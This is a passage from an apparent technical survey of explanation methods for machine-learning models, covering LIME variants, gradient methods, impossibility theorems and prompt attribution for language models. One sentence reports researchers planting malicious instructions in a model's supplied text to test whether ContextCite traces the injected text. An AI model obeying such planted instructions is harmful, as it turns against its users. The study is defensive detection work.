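Zhou and colleagues compared 20 runs of each method on one patient from a breast cancer dataset. LIME used 1,000 samples, and S-LIME could use up to 10,000. For the top five features, the average Jaccard index between runs was 0.59 for LIME and 0.85 for S-LIME. For lists of fewer than five features, every S-LIME run selected the same features.

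A harder experiment used a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, which gave LIME 600 features. LIME's average Jaccard index was between 0.17 and 0.37, depending on the patient and the length of the feature list. S-LIME scored between 0.78 and 1.00, but it could use up to 100,000 samples per run, so much of the improvement may come from the extra queries. The advantage of S-LIME's statistical test is that an analyst can use it to decide when to stop sampling.

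S-LIME reduces sampling variation in the choice of features, but it doesn't control the error in their coefficients or correct an unsuitable surrogate. Zhou and colleagues caution that a linear model with a few features might not be suitable for this network.

### Intervals around the coefficients

Slack and colleagues' BayesLIME leaves the coefficients as they are and adds a credible interval to each, a range that should contain the large-sample value with a stated probability. It treats the surrogate's errors as random noise, with more noise allowed for distant samples. After a small first batch of queries, it also estimates how many the analyst will need in total:

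N ≈ 4s² / (π̄ · (W / 1.96)²)

Here s² is the surrogate's average squared error after weighting, π̄ is the average kernel weight and W is the margin allowed on either side of the coefficient in a 95% interval. For "not bad" with equal weights, a margin of 0.05 takes about 310 queries and one of 0.01 takes about 7,800. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 further queries at the stricter levels of certainty, so no single default suits every input.

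Slack and colleagues checked the 95% intervals by computing them from 100 samples and comparing them with coefficients computed from 10,000. The intervals contained the 10,000-sample coefficient between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME, and between 87.9% and 98.4% for the KernelSHAP version, so they are fairly reliable as estimates of sampling error.

The intervals don't cover the difference between the surrogate and the model. With enough queries, the interval for "not" would narrow around 0.35, although deleting "not" from the full sentence lowers the score by 0.8. BayesLIME reports the surrogate's error separately for this reason. Slack and colleagues also found that the intervals became unreliable when they started from strong prior assumptions. Such assumptions can make runs agree by pulling them all towards the same guess.

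Choosing masks by their expected usefulness can save queries. On photographs of French bulldogs, BayesLIME's explanations stabilized within a couple of hundred queries when it sampled mainly the masks with the most uncertain predicted outputs, while random sampling took over 1,000. A newer method with the same aim, in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), produced narrower 90% intervals than BayesLIME in examples from two financial datasets. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the large-sample value about 90% of the time.

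### Masked queries as a noisy channel

*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats finding the minimum number of queries, even for an ideal algorithm, as a communication problem. The explanation is a message, each mask is a signal sent into a noisy channel, and the model's output is what comes out of the channel.

If k of d features matter, identifying them takes about k · log₂(d/k) bits of information when k is much smaller than d. If one query conveys at most b bits, the number of queries T must satisfy

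T > (k / b) · log₂(d / k)

There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five patches out of 50, so identifying the right five requires 21 bits. At 0.1 bits per query, that takes at least 210 queries. Cutting the same image into 100 patches raises the minimum only to about 260. If every patch matters and the analyst wants all the coefficients, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of patches.

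The bound assumes that exactly k features matter, that their effects add up and that everything else is independent Gaussian noise. It also counts an explanation as wrong if it misses even one of the k features. A real model's interactions aren't independent noise, since the same mask always produces the same output. Karakaya and Ercetin describe Gaussian noise as the worst case, which gives a lower limit on b, the amount of information a query can convey. But underestimating b overstates the number of queries needed, so for a real model the formula is a guide to how the requirement grows, not a proven minimum.

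The first experiment simulated 12 features, of which two mattered. A search through all 66 possible pairs became reliable with close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. Lasso needed more queries, and ordinary least squares, which resembles KernelSHAP's regression, needed the most. Some failures therefore come from the fitting method, even when the model's outputs contain enough information.

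Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and a stand-in model that added up the brightness of the face, with noise. With 300 queries, the explanation located the face when the image had well under 150 patches, but failed as the number approached 300. This is a good reason to use fewer, larger patches, but it isn't strong evidence for the formula, because a regression with 300 outputs can't determine more than 300 coefficients without further assumptions, whereas the bound for a sparse explanation rises only slowly with the number of patches. In a third experiment, strong interactions caused errors even without noise. All the experiments used simulated models, so the theory still has to be tested on a trained one.

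### What the queries cost

Studies differ widely in how many queries they use. *DECAF* (You, 2026) lists 49 model calls per image for occlusion and 256 for RISE, far fewer than the 4,000 masks mentioned earlier. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used about 440 calls to estimate Shapley values for one loan with 21 features. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) applied KernelSHAP to 100 adjectives with only 200 masks per question, but still made about 1.4 million calls across 285 questions, five language models and several follow-up tests.

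In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), 2,160 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, cost $2.72 in total, and the median call took 1.3 seconds. The prompts and answers averaged about 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call. The table applies these figures to different numbers of queries.

| Queries | What they would pay for | Cost | Time, one call after another |
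|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | One KernelSHAP explanation with few masks | $0.25 | 4 minutes |
| 440 | Shapley values for one loan | $0.55 | 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | One LIME explanation | $6.30 | 1.8 hours |
| 100,000 | Twenty repeated LIME runs | $126 | 36 hours |

Running calls in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total cost. Llama-3-8B cost about 70 times less per call in the same study. Larger models and longer inputs can cost much more.

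When only a few queries are practical, it helps to choose each mask based on earlier answers, as Anchors does when it compares rules. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) tested this approach with 20, 40 and 60 queries to find which parts of a supplied text a language model had relied on. On two question-answering datasets, the adaptive method with 40 queries often did better than SHAP with 60. A method with a Lasso surrogate performed poorly at these query counts. The differences narrowed as the number of queries increased.

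### What an analyst should report

Repeating LIME shows how much its explanations vary between runs, which a single run can't. Averaging ten runs of 1,000 queries is also roughly as accurate as one run of 10,000, if all the runs fit the same features. About ten runs should often be enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability estimates for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, apart from a mild distortion on one dataset with only five runs.

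The choice of stability score also matters. The Jaccard index ignores the order of the features. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses the average rank correlation between pairs of runs, which captures order but not the size of the coefficients. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and measured agreement on the ranking of the top ten superpixels. LIME averaged 0.889, where 1 means complete agreement. This figure isn't directly comparable with the index below 0.4 in Tan and colleagues' example, because the two studies used different scores and Tan and colleagues' figure is for a single image.

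A useful report would therefore include the following:

- the number of queries per run and in total, with the seeds, so that someone else can reproduce the result
- each coefficient's average and its interval, with a note of any features whose order changes between runs
- the surrogate's R² on fresh masks that played no part in the fit
- the results for a few slightly altered inputs, explained with the same masks as the original so that much of the sampling error cancels

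The R² is necessary even when the runs agree closely. For "not bad" with equal weights, the R² stays at 0.42 no matter how many queries the analyst makes.

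## When do queries and gradients give the same explanation?

Someone who has a neural network's weights can explain a prediction without making thousands of queries. Backpropagation, the method used to train networks, works back from the output through the layers to calculate how much each number in the network affects it, and it can continue all the way to the input. One forward pass computes the output, and one backward pass computes the output's rate of change with respect to every input feature. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values. Someone without the weights who changed one value at a time would need 150,529 queries to estimate the same rates, including one for the unchanged photograph.

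### Four gradient methods

The plain gradient method uses ∇f(x), the rate at which the output changes with each input feature, directly as the explanation. This explanation is often noisy because the slope of a network's output can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients at randomly perturbed copies of the input.

Integrated Gradients measures each feature's contribution relative to a baseline input r, such as a black image:

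IG_j = (x_j − r_j) · average of ∂f/∂x_j along the straight line from r to x

The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), as KernelSHAP's do. A simpler related method, gradient × input, multiplies each feature's value by its gradient at x.

Grad-CAM works inside convolutional networks. It takes the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the activations of one layer, usually the last convolutional one. Each channel of that layer is a small map of where a pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map to get that map's weight, then sums the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap.

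| Method | What it needs from inside the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The gradient with respect to the input | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | The same | One of each per noisy copy |
| Integrated Gradients | The same | One of each per point sampled on the line |
| Grad-CAM | One layer's activations and the gradient with respect to them | One forward pass, and a backward pass as far as that layer |

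These scores don't all have the same units. Suppose a loan model adds 0.01 to its output for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000. The gradient is 0.01 per £1,000. With a baseline income of zero, Integrated Gradients and occlusion both give 0.30. The gradient is therefore comparable to a fitted slope, and Integrated Gradients to occlusion or KernelSHAP.

### Why a fitted line can equal an average gradient

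*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), proves that SmoothGrad and one version of LIME have the same expected output. The version, C-LIME, works on continuous features. It draws altered inputs a from a Gaussian distribution centred on x, queries the model and fits a linear regression with equal weights. It doesn't bin or mask any features, and it puts no penalty on the coefficients. If SmoothGrad uses the same Gaussian, both methods approach

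Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

as the number of samples grows. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) lists how strongly the output varies together with each feature. If every feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the score of feature i is simply cov(a_i, f(a)) / σ².

In the regression half of the proof, C-LIME chooses the slopes w and constant b that minimise E[(f(a) − w·a − b)²]. At the minimum, the errors average zero and don't correlate with any feature, since otherwise changing b or w would reduce the expected squared error. So cov(a, f(a)) = cov(a, w·a) = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of a, and therefore w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

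The SmoothGrad half uses Stein's lemma, a property of Gaussian distributions:

cov(a, f(a)) = Σ · E[∇f(a)]

With one feature, the lemma follows from the shape of the bell curve. If p(a) is its height, its slope is p′(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ². Therefore

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x)·f(a)·p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a)·p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a)·p(a) da

The last step is integration by parts, which moves the derivative from the bell curve to the model. The regression compares outputs on one side of the instance with outputs on the other. The difference between two such outputs is the sum of the small rises and falls between them, so the comparison is an average of slopes. With Gaussian sampling, it is the same average that SmoothGrad takes. For the earlier cubic, the derivative 3x² − 1 averages to 3s² − 1, which was the slope of the fitted line.

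Agarwal and colleagues checked the result on small neural networks trained on simulated data (two features), company bankruptcies (15 features) and online shopping sessions (11 features). The two explanations became more similar as the number of samples grew, and matched closely by about 100. The test suited the theorem because the networks were smooth and the researchers had discarded all categorical columns.

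### Shared robustness, different sample sizes

Because the two expected explanations are identical, they are equally sensitive to small changes in the input. Agarwal and colleagues state that if the length of the model's gradient never exceeds G, moving the input by a distance t changes the explanation by at most t·G/(2σ). The constant is too small by a factor of two. For f(a) = |a|, G is 1, but the expected explanation changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0, which exceeds 0.5/σ. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the full area between two probability curves, but the inequality bounds half that area. Correcting this gives a bound of t·G/σ.

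Even after the correction, wider noise makes both explanations steadier, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of features. With G = 1 and σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.01 changes either explanation by at most 0.02, apart from sampling error.

Sampling error is where the methods differ. To bring the explanation within ε of its limit with probability 1 − δ, these numbers of samples are enough, where d is the number of features and C stands for an unspecified constant in each case:

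SmoothGrad: n ≥ C · (G/ε)² · ln(d/δ)

C-LIME: n ≥ C · d · ln(d/δ) / m²

The second bound assumes outputs between −1 and 1, and m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ². Both bounds contain 1/ε², but C-LIME's has an extra factor of d. This is consistent with C-LIME getting less information per sample, since a query returns one number and a gradient contains d.

Neither formula is much help in choosing how many samples to use. Both give a sufficient number, and the experiments needed far fewer. The C-LIME bound also grows as σ shrinks, whereas both methods converged faster in the experiments when σ was small. The dependence on ‖x‖, the length of the input vector, looks like an artefact of the proof too, because a regression with a constant term gives the same slopes if every input shifts by the same amount. The experiments did agree with the theory that SmoothGrad has the advantage.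 It was steadier than C-LIME at the same number of samples, and it came close to its limit with about 200.

### A jump that the gradient misses

The equivalence fails for a model as simple as a step. Let f(a) be 1 if a is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and explain the output at x = 0. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. A random sample almost never lands exactly on the jump, so SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME's slope is

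E[a · f(a)] / σ² = 1 / (σ√(2π))

which is 0.40 for σ = 1 and 3.99 for σ = 0.1. The regression detects the jump because it compares outputs on the two sides. Averaging slopes misses it because all of the rise happens at a single point.

Agarwal and colleagues' version of Stein's lemma requires only that the derivative exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A step function meets both conditions, but the lemma fails for it. The lemma needs the stronger condition that integrating the derivative recovers the function. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have outputs with kinks but no jumps, and they meet this condition.

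Decision trees, and the random forests and boosted trees built from them, do not satisfy this condition. In the earlier example, where the tree's output changes only at an income of £30,000, the gradient is zero for an applicant who earns £29,900. If the output rises by 0.2 at that threshold and the noise has a standard deviation of £2,000, C-LIME estimates a slope of about 0.04 per £1,000. For these models, querying is more informative than differentiating, even for the person who built them. The same applies to any model that returns only a label, since a label changes in jumps.

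### Bins, missing words and saturated outputs

Ordinary LIME also differs from C-LIME in ways that keep its explanations from matching SmoothGrad's. For tabular data, it bins the feature values, and Garreau and von Luxburg remark that this step loses the obvious link with the gradient. On their test model, 10·x1 − 10·x2, C-LIME and SmoothGrad would both give 10 and −10, whereas LIME with binning gives coefficients of unequal magnitude.

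Small Gaussian changes aren't possible in text itself. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and SmoothGrad can add noise to those numbers, but the result may not correspond to any word. Someone who can submit only text can't query the model with such an embedding. LIME deletes whole words instead.

Gradients can still reproduce some deletion scores if we treat each word's presence as a dial from 0 to 1. Suppose the earlier formula for "This is not bad" holds at every setting of the dials:

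score = 0.4 − 0.1·not − 0.3·bad + 0.9·not·bad

At the full sentence, the gradient is 0.8 for "not" and 0.6 for "bad". These values equal the drops that occlusion finds, because the formula is linear in each dial when the other is held fixed. Integrated Gradients turns both dials up together from zero and averages the slope. This gives −0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.35 for "not" and −0.3 + 0.9/2 = 0.15 for "bad", the same scores as KernelSHAP.

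*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) proves more generally that Shapley values equal Integrated Gradients, averaged over a distribution of baselines, up to second-order terms, which include products of two features. The two methods can differ when the model has higher-order terms. For x1²·x2 with both features at 1 and a baseline of zero, KernelSHAP gives each feature 1/2, while Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2. KernelSHAP gives the same result for x1·x2 because it only sets each feature to 0 or 1, where the two functions are equal. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at points in between, where the functions differ.

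For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that a superpixel's LIME coefficient resembles the sum of Integrated Gradients over its pixels. The reason is clear in a linear model, where hiding a superpixel changes the output by the sum over its pixels of each pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its fill colour. Integrated Gradients adds up the same products when the fill is its baseline.

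Saturation is a particular problem for the plain gradient. A classifier's output is saturated when it is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes to the input hardly move it. Suppose the log-odds of spam are −4, plus 6 for each of two suspicious words. An email with both words then has a spam probability of 0.9997.

| Method | Score for each word |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.002 |
| Occlusion | 0.12 |
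| Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP, from neither word | 0.49 |

All three scores are correct. Slightly weakening one word would barely change the probability, deleting it lowers the probability to 0.88, and the two words together raise it from 0.02 to nearly 1. In log-odds, every method gives each word a score of 6. Saturation doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, because it would affect SmoothGrad and C-LIME equally if they used the same noise.

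### One framework for both kinds of method

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the comparison to eight methods. They describe each one as finding the simple model g that best approximates f near the instance:

choose g to minimise E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

The random variable ξ determines how the method alters the input, and the loss ℓ measures the difference between f and g. In all eight cases, g is linear. The methods differ in which inputs they alter and in whether g must match the model's outputs or its gradients.

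| Method | Altered inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | The instance plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | The instance plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The instance scaled by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Gradients |
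| LIME | Random features removed, with weights that fall with distance | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random features removed, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

The last three rows use masks instead of continuous noise. Masks are either 0 or 1, so there is no gradient with respect to them, and Han and colleagues need a separate theorem for these rows. They also note that LIME with binary features isn't strictly an approximation of f, because f and g take different kinds of input. The framework doesn't cover Grad-CAM.

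A result called the no-free-lunch theorem follows from this description. Let G be the set of simple models allowed as explanations, and let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error over all possible inputs that any model in G can achieve when approximating f. Any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error of at least d(f, G) somewhere in another. For example, suppose f(a) = |a| for inputs between −1 and 1, and G contains only straight lines. The best single line is horizontal at 0.5, so d(f, G) is 0.5. A line fitted to positive inputs is g(a) = a, which matches f exactly there but is wrong by 2 at a = −1.

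Because the theorem assumes very little about f or g, it establishes only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may consist of inputs nobody cares about. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can hold everywhere. The theorem is still useful because it shows that we can't say which method is most faithful until we specify the neighbourhood.

### What the impossibility results assume

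A stronger negative result applies to KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes slightly. They prove that this person can't be sure of doing better than random guessing, under four premises:

- The method is complete, which means its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
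- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature is continuous near the instance, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the person cares about.
- The model could be almost any piecewise linear function. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

For example, three models that each take one feature, x, can all return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the instance x = 1. Model A's output rises steadily between these points. Model B's output rises to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat. Model C's output rises to 2 by the halfway point and then falls to 1.

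| Model | Score of the feature | Slope at x = 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |

With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for all three. Interpreting that score as "raising this feature raises the output" is right for A but wrong for B and C. The plain gradient distinguishes them, and so does one more query at 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that repeatedly evaluating the model to answer a specific question can outperform more elaborate feature scores.

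The theorem rules out a demanding guarantee, that the person's method of inference works for every model in the class. A trained model is not an arbitrary one, so the theorem alone doesn't show that KernelSHAP usually misleads people. But the paper also reports failures on eight real tabular and image datasets. It cites a clinical trial analysis in which researchers mistakenly took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

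The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues put in a separate group of local methods. It is therefore narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which describes it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The local methods fail in a more familiar way, when someone applies them to changes larger than the neighbourhood they used.

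*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the Rashomon property holds, meaning that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose one loan model uses annual income and an equally accurate one uses take-home pay. A faithful ranking puts a different feature first for each model, so it isn't stable when a lender retrains. A ranking that ties the two features is stable but incomplete. This conflict arises whether the scores come from queries or gradients, but not when explaining one fixed model.

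All these results depend on how much the reader already knows about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation reveals nothing tangible about a complex model unless someone can vouch that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. One such assurance might be the limit on the gradient that the corrected robustness bound for SmoothGrad and C-LIME requires. A developer may be able to prove this limit, but an outsider can't establish it with queries alone.

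### Recent tests on images

Gu and colleagues compared methods that use only queries with methods that use gradients on photographs divided into 64 regions. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the model's output as regions are restored in ranked order, so higher is better. The deletion score is the same area as regions are removed in that order, so lower is better. The table gives results for photographs that the models classified correctly. CLIP RN101 is an image classifier trained on captions, and ResNet-101 is a conventional one.

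| Method | Access | CLIP RN101, insertion / deletion | ResNet-101, insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Queries | 0.450 / 0.111 | 0.622 / 0.248 |
| HSIC | Queries | 0.434 / 0.116 | 0.625 / 0.227 |
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 0.339 / 0.210 | 0.466 / 0.375 |
| IG2, an Integrated Gradients method | Gradients | 0.343 / 0.219 | not reported |
| IGOS++ | Gradients | 0.259 / 0.193 | 0.484 / 0.356 |
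| Greedy search | Queries | 0.668 / 0.046 | 0.841 / 0.130 |

Like RISE, HSIC uses random masks, but it measures the statistical dependence between each region's presence and the output. Greedy search repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. It took about 4,080 queries per photograph. The query methods beat the gradient methods on both measures and both models. The comparison left out LIME, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, so it doesn't test the pair of methods that the 2021 theorem connects.

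Greedy search also beat the gradient-based methods on two models that answer questions about images. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, its lead was smaller than in the table. It had an insertion score of 0.931 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.915 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, while the best gradient-based method, IGOS++, scored 0.775 and 0.788. Its lead was larger than in the table on RePOPE, which in this experiment tested whether the chosen regions could recover a corrected answer. Greedy search scored 0.806 and 0.768, and neither gradient-based method exceeded 0.375. Gu and colleagues argue that gradients are unreliable here because the answer depends on how visual and language information combine. The test hid parts of the image, so it provides no evidence about methods that score the words of a text.

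### Why deletion tests favour methods that delete

An insertion or deletion test measures how the output changes when large parts of an input are removed. RISE and HSIC estimate that effect, while a plain gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. For example, let f = x1 + 10·x2, with x1 = 5, x2 = 0.1 and a baseline of zero. The gradient ranks x2 first because the output is ten times as sensitive to it as to x1. But deleting x1 lowers the output by 5, and deleting x2 lowers it by only 1, so the gradient's ranking would score poorly on a deletion test even though the gradient is correct. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 5 and 1, which match the effects of deletion, so that ranking would score well.

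A test could just as easily favour SmoothGrad and C-LIME. It could add small Gaussian noise to the input and measure the squared error of each explanation's predicted change in output. The explanation that minimises this error is Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), so for a smooth model both methods would score best by design if they used the same noise as the test.

Search methods have a further advantage because they optimise the score that the test measures. Gu and colleagues make this point about ordered search in general. Their own method, TRACE, looks for a fixed number of regions that give the target answer the highest probability when everything else is hidden. In their test on RePOPE, showing Qwen2.5-VL-3B only those regions produced the corrected answer in 255 of 270 cases. IGOS++ succeeded in 196, even though the test tried its regions at every cut-off. This is good evidence that TRACE finds regions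 that can change an answer, but it does not show that the model relied on those regions when it saw the whole image, particularly as the masked images are off-distribution.

Part of the advantage disappears if the test uses a different filler from the method. Chanchal and colleagues went further and converted LIME and Grad-CAM heatmaps into small sets of pixels sufficient for the original label, so that both methods produced the same kind of explanation. Their test on new backgrounds still gives higher scores to pixels that are sufficient by themselves, which a gradient isn't designed to find. Testing on a model whose workings are known, as the LIME paper did in 2016, avoids this circularity, but such models are usually much simpler than the ones people need explained.

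### Masks found by gradient descent

Some methods hide parts of an image and still need access to the network's internals. Gu and colleagues trace the approach to Fong and Vedaldi's Meaningful Perturbation (2017), and IGOS++ is a later example. The general procedure is as follows:

1. Give each cell of a mask a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible).
2. Blend the photograph with a blurred or blank copy according to the mask, and run the network.
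3. Backpropagate from the output to the mask, to find which cells to raise or lower.
4. Adjust the mask, with a penalty that keeps the selected region small, and repeat.

Step 3 requires gradients, so a customer with only an API can't use these methods, although researchers often classify them as perturbation-based. TRACE solves a similar problem with queries alone. In each of five rounds, it tries 32 random masks, keeps the best seven and makes their regions more likely in the next round.

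A continuous mask also has to be converted into a definite set of regions at the end, which may lose information. Gu and colleagues ran greedy searches on 100 photographs, starting from different sets of regions. Starting from TRACE's sets gave an insertion score of 0.872. Starting from continuous masks rounded to whole regions gave scores between 0.812 and 0.821, slightly worse than the 0.825 to 0.827 from random starting sets.

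On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, using gradients didn't make the search faster, and it took more memory because the backward pass needs stored activations from the forward pass. IGOS++, which uses gradients, took 22.5 seconds per example and 93.9 gigabytes of memory, or 18.9 gigabytes with memory-saving settings. TRACE, which uses queries instead, took 22.3 seconds, 13.4 gigabytes and about 164 queries, but it returned a single set of regions rather than a full ranking.

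## Can a language model be explained through its API alone?

The methods described so far explain a number, such as the probability of a label. A language model usually returns text, so there is no single score that rises or falls when the input changes. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) points out that most attribution methods need a standardised output format or a known right answer, and open-ended text may have neither. Prompts are also long. A question with a few retrieved articles can run to hundreds of sentences, and the user pays for all the text left in each altered copy. Many models also sample their answers at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

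Most methods keep LIME's procedure of masking parts of the input, querying the model and fitting a simple surrogate, but they also convert each response into a number. The explanation describes how much each part of the prompt contributed to one answer.

### Turning an answer into a number

If the model's probabilities are available, the usual score is the log-probability of the original answer. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) average it over the answer's ℓ tokens:

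score = (1/ℓ) · Σ_t log p(y_t | altered prompt, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here y_t is token t of the original answer. The program calculates how likely the model would be to write that answer after the change to the prompt, without generating a new one. Averaging stops long answers from scoring badly just because they are long. For example, an answer of 20 tokens has a total probability of only 0.12 even if each token has a probability of 0.9.

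This score needs the probabilities of tokens that the model might no longer choose, and an API that reports probabilities only for the text it has just generated may not provide them. If the API returns only text, the program has to generate a new answer for each altered prompt and compare it with the original answer. The main options are as follows.

| Score | What it measures | How it can mislead |
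|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original answer | How likely the model is to write the same words | A new wording looks like a new answer |
| Embedding similarity | How close the two answers are as lists of numbers | "Opened in 1932" and "opened in 1923" may look nearly identical |
| BERTScore | How well the words of one answer match those of the other | The same |
| Entailment | Whether a separate model predicts that one answer follows from the other | The separate model makes mistakes |
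| A judge's rating | How far another language model thinks the answers agree | The rating may depend on the judge and its instructions |

An API that returns only text also hides small effects, as does a classifier that returns only labels. If the model samples its answers, repeated calls can reveal a drop in the original answer's probability, but estimating a probability of 0.60 to within 0.1 takes about 92 calls for a single mask.

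Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these scores on news summaries, but did not include a judge's rating. Explanations based on log-probability did well whichever score was used to evaluate them, so the researchers recommend log-probability when it is available. Among the text-only scores, BERTScore approximated it most closely. In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners thought the BERTScore explanations were more faithful than the log-probability ones. The researchers take this as a sign that text-only access may sometimes lose nothing, but acknowledge that the survey measured perception, not fidelity.

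### Four passages and one answer

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and a search tool adds four passages, A to D, to the prompt. The model answers "1932". Four passages have 16 possible masks, so we can test every mask and record the probability of "1932" under each. Passages A and C describe the bridge's design and traffic and make no difference, so each row below covers four masks. The columns show three possible situations.

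| Present | Only B gives the year | B and D both give it | The answer needs B and D together |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A linear surrogate with equal weights gives these coefficients, and the last two rows show what else we could calculate from the same queries.

| | Only B gives the year | B and D both give it | The answer needs B and D together |
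|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coefficient of D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Drop when B alone is removed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Extra term for the pair | 0 | −0.8 | +0.8 |

In the first situation, every method finds passage B. In the second, removing one passage at a time gives both a score of zero, as in the earlier "or" example. The linear surrogate does better, giving each passage 0.4, but it gives the same coefficients in the third situation, where removing either passage ruins the answer. A user who reads only the coefficients therefore can't tell a repeated passage from an essential one. The pair term distinguishes the two situations because it is negative when the passages repeat the same information and positive when the answer needs both.

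### ContextCite: a few dozen masks

*ContextCite*, by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), applies the linear approach to longer prompts. It divides the supplied text into sentences and works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
2. Calculate the probability p that the model would write the original response, or one chosen statement from it.
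3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat for 32 to 256 subsets.
5. Fit a linear model with the Lasso and use its weights as the scores.

Fitting the surrogate to log-odds keeps its predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. In the second situation above, a surrogate fitted to probabilities predicts 1.1 when both passages are present, while one fitted to log-odds predicts 0.96. The Lasso helps because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the response.

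Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets covering question answering and news summaries. They deleted the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, which included attention weights, gradients and removing one sentence at a time. They also planted malicious instructions in the supplied text. When the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

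Unlike ordinary citations, ContextCite's scores can identify the sentence that led to a claim even if no sentence supports it, as when the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution, in contrast to corroborative attribution, which looks for supporting evidence.

### MExGen: from sentences to words

ContextCite needs probabilities, but MExGen, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed, also works with text alone. It saves queries by scoring large units first and dividing only the most important ones. Suppose a document has 20 sentences of 15 words each, and the method uses ten queries per unit. Scoring all 300 words would take 3,000 queries. Scoring the sentences takes 200, and splitting the top three into words leaves 62 units (17 sentences and 45 words), which take another 620. The total of 820 queries would cost about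 $1 at the Claude Haiku 4.5 price given earlier.

One version, C-LIME (unrelated to the C-LIME that matches SmoothGrad), fits a linear surrogate but masks only a few units at a time, so the altered prompts stay close to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with PartitionSHAP, the standard text method in the SHAP software. They removed the text each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the answer changed. A larger change means a better ranking.

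| Model and task | Access | C-LIME | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart, XSUM news summaries | Probabilities | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Flan-UL2, XSUM news summaries | Text only | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
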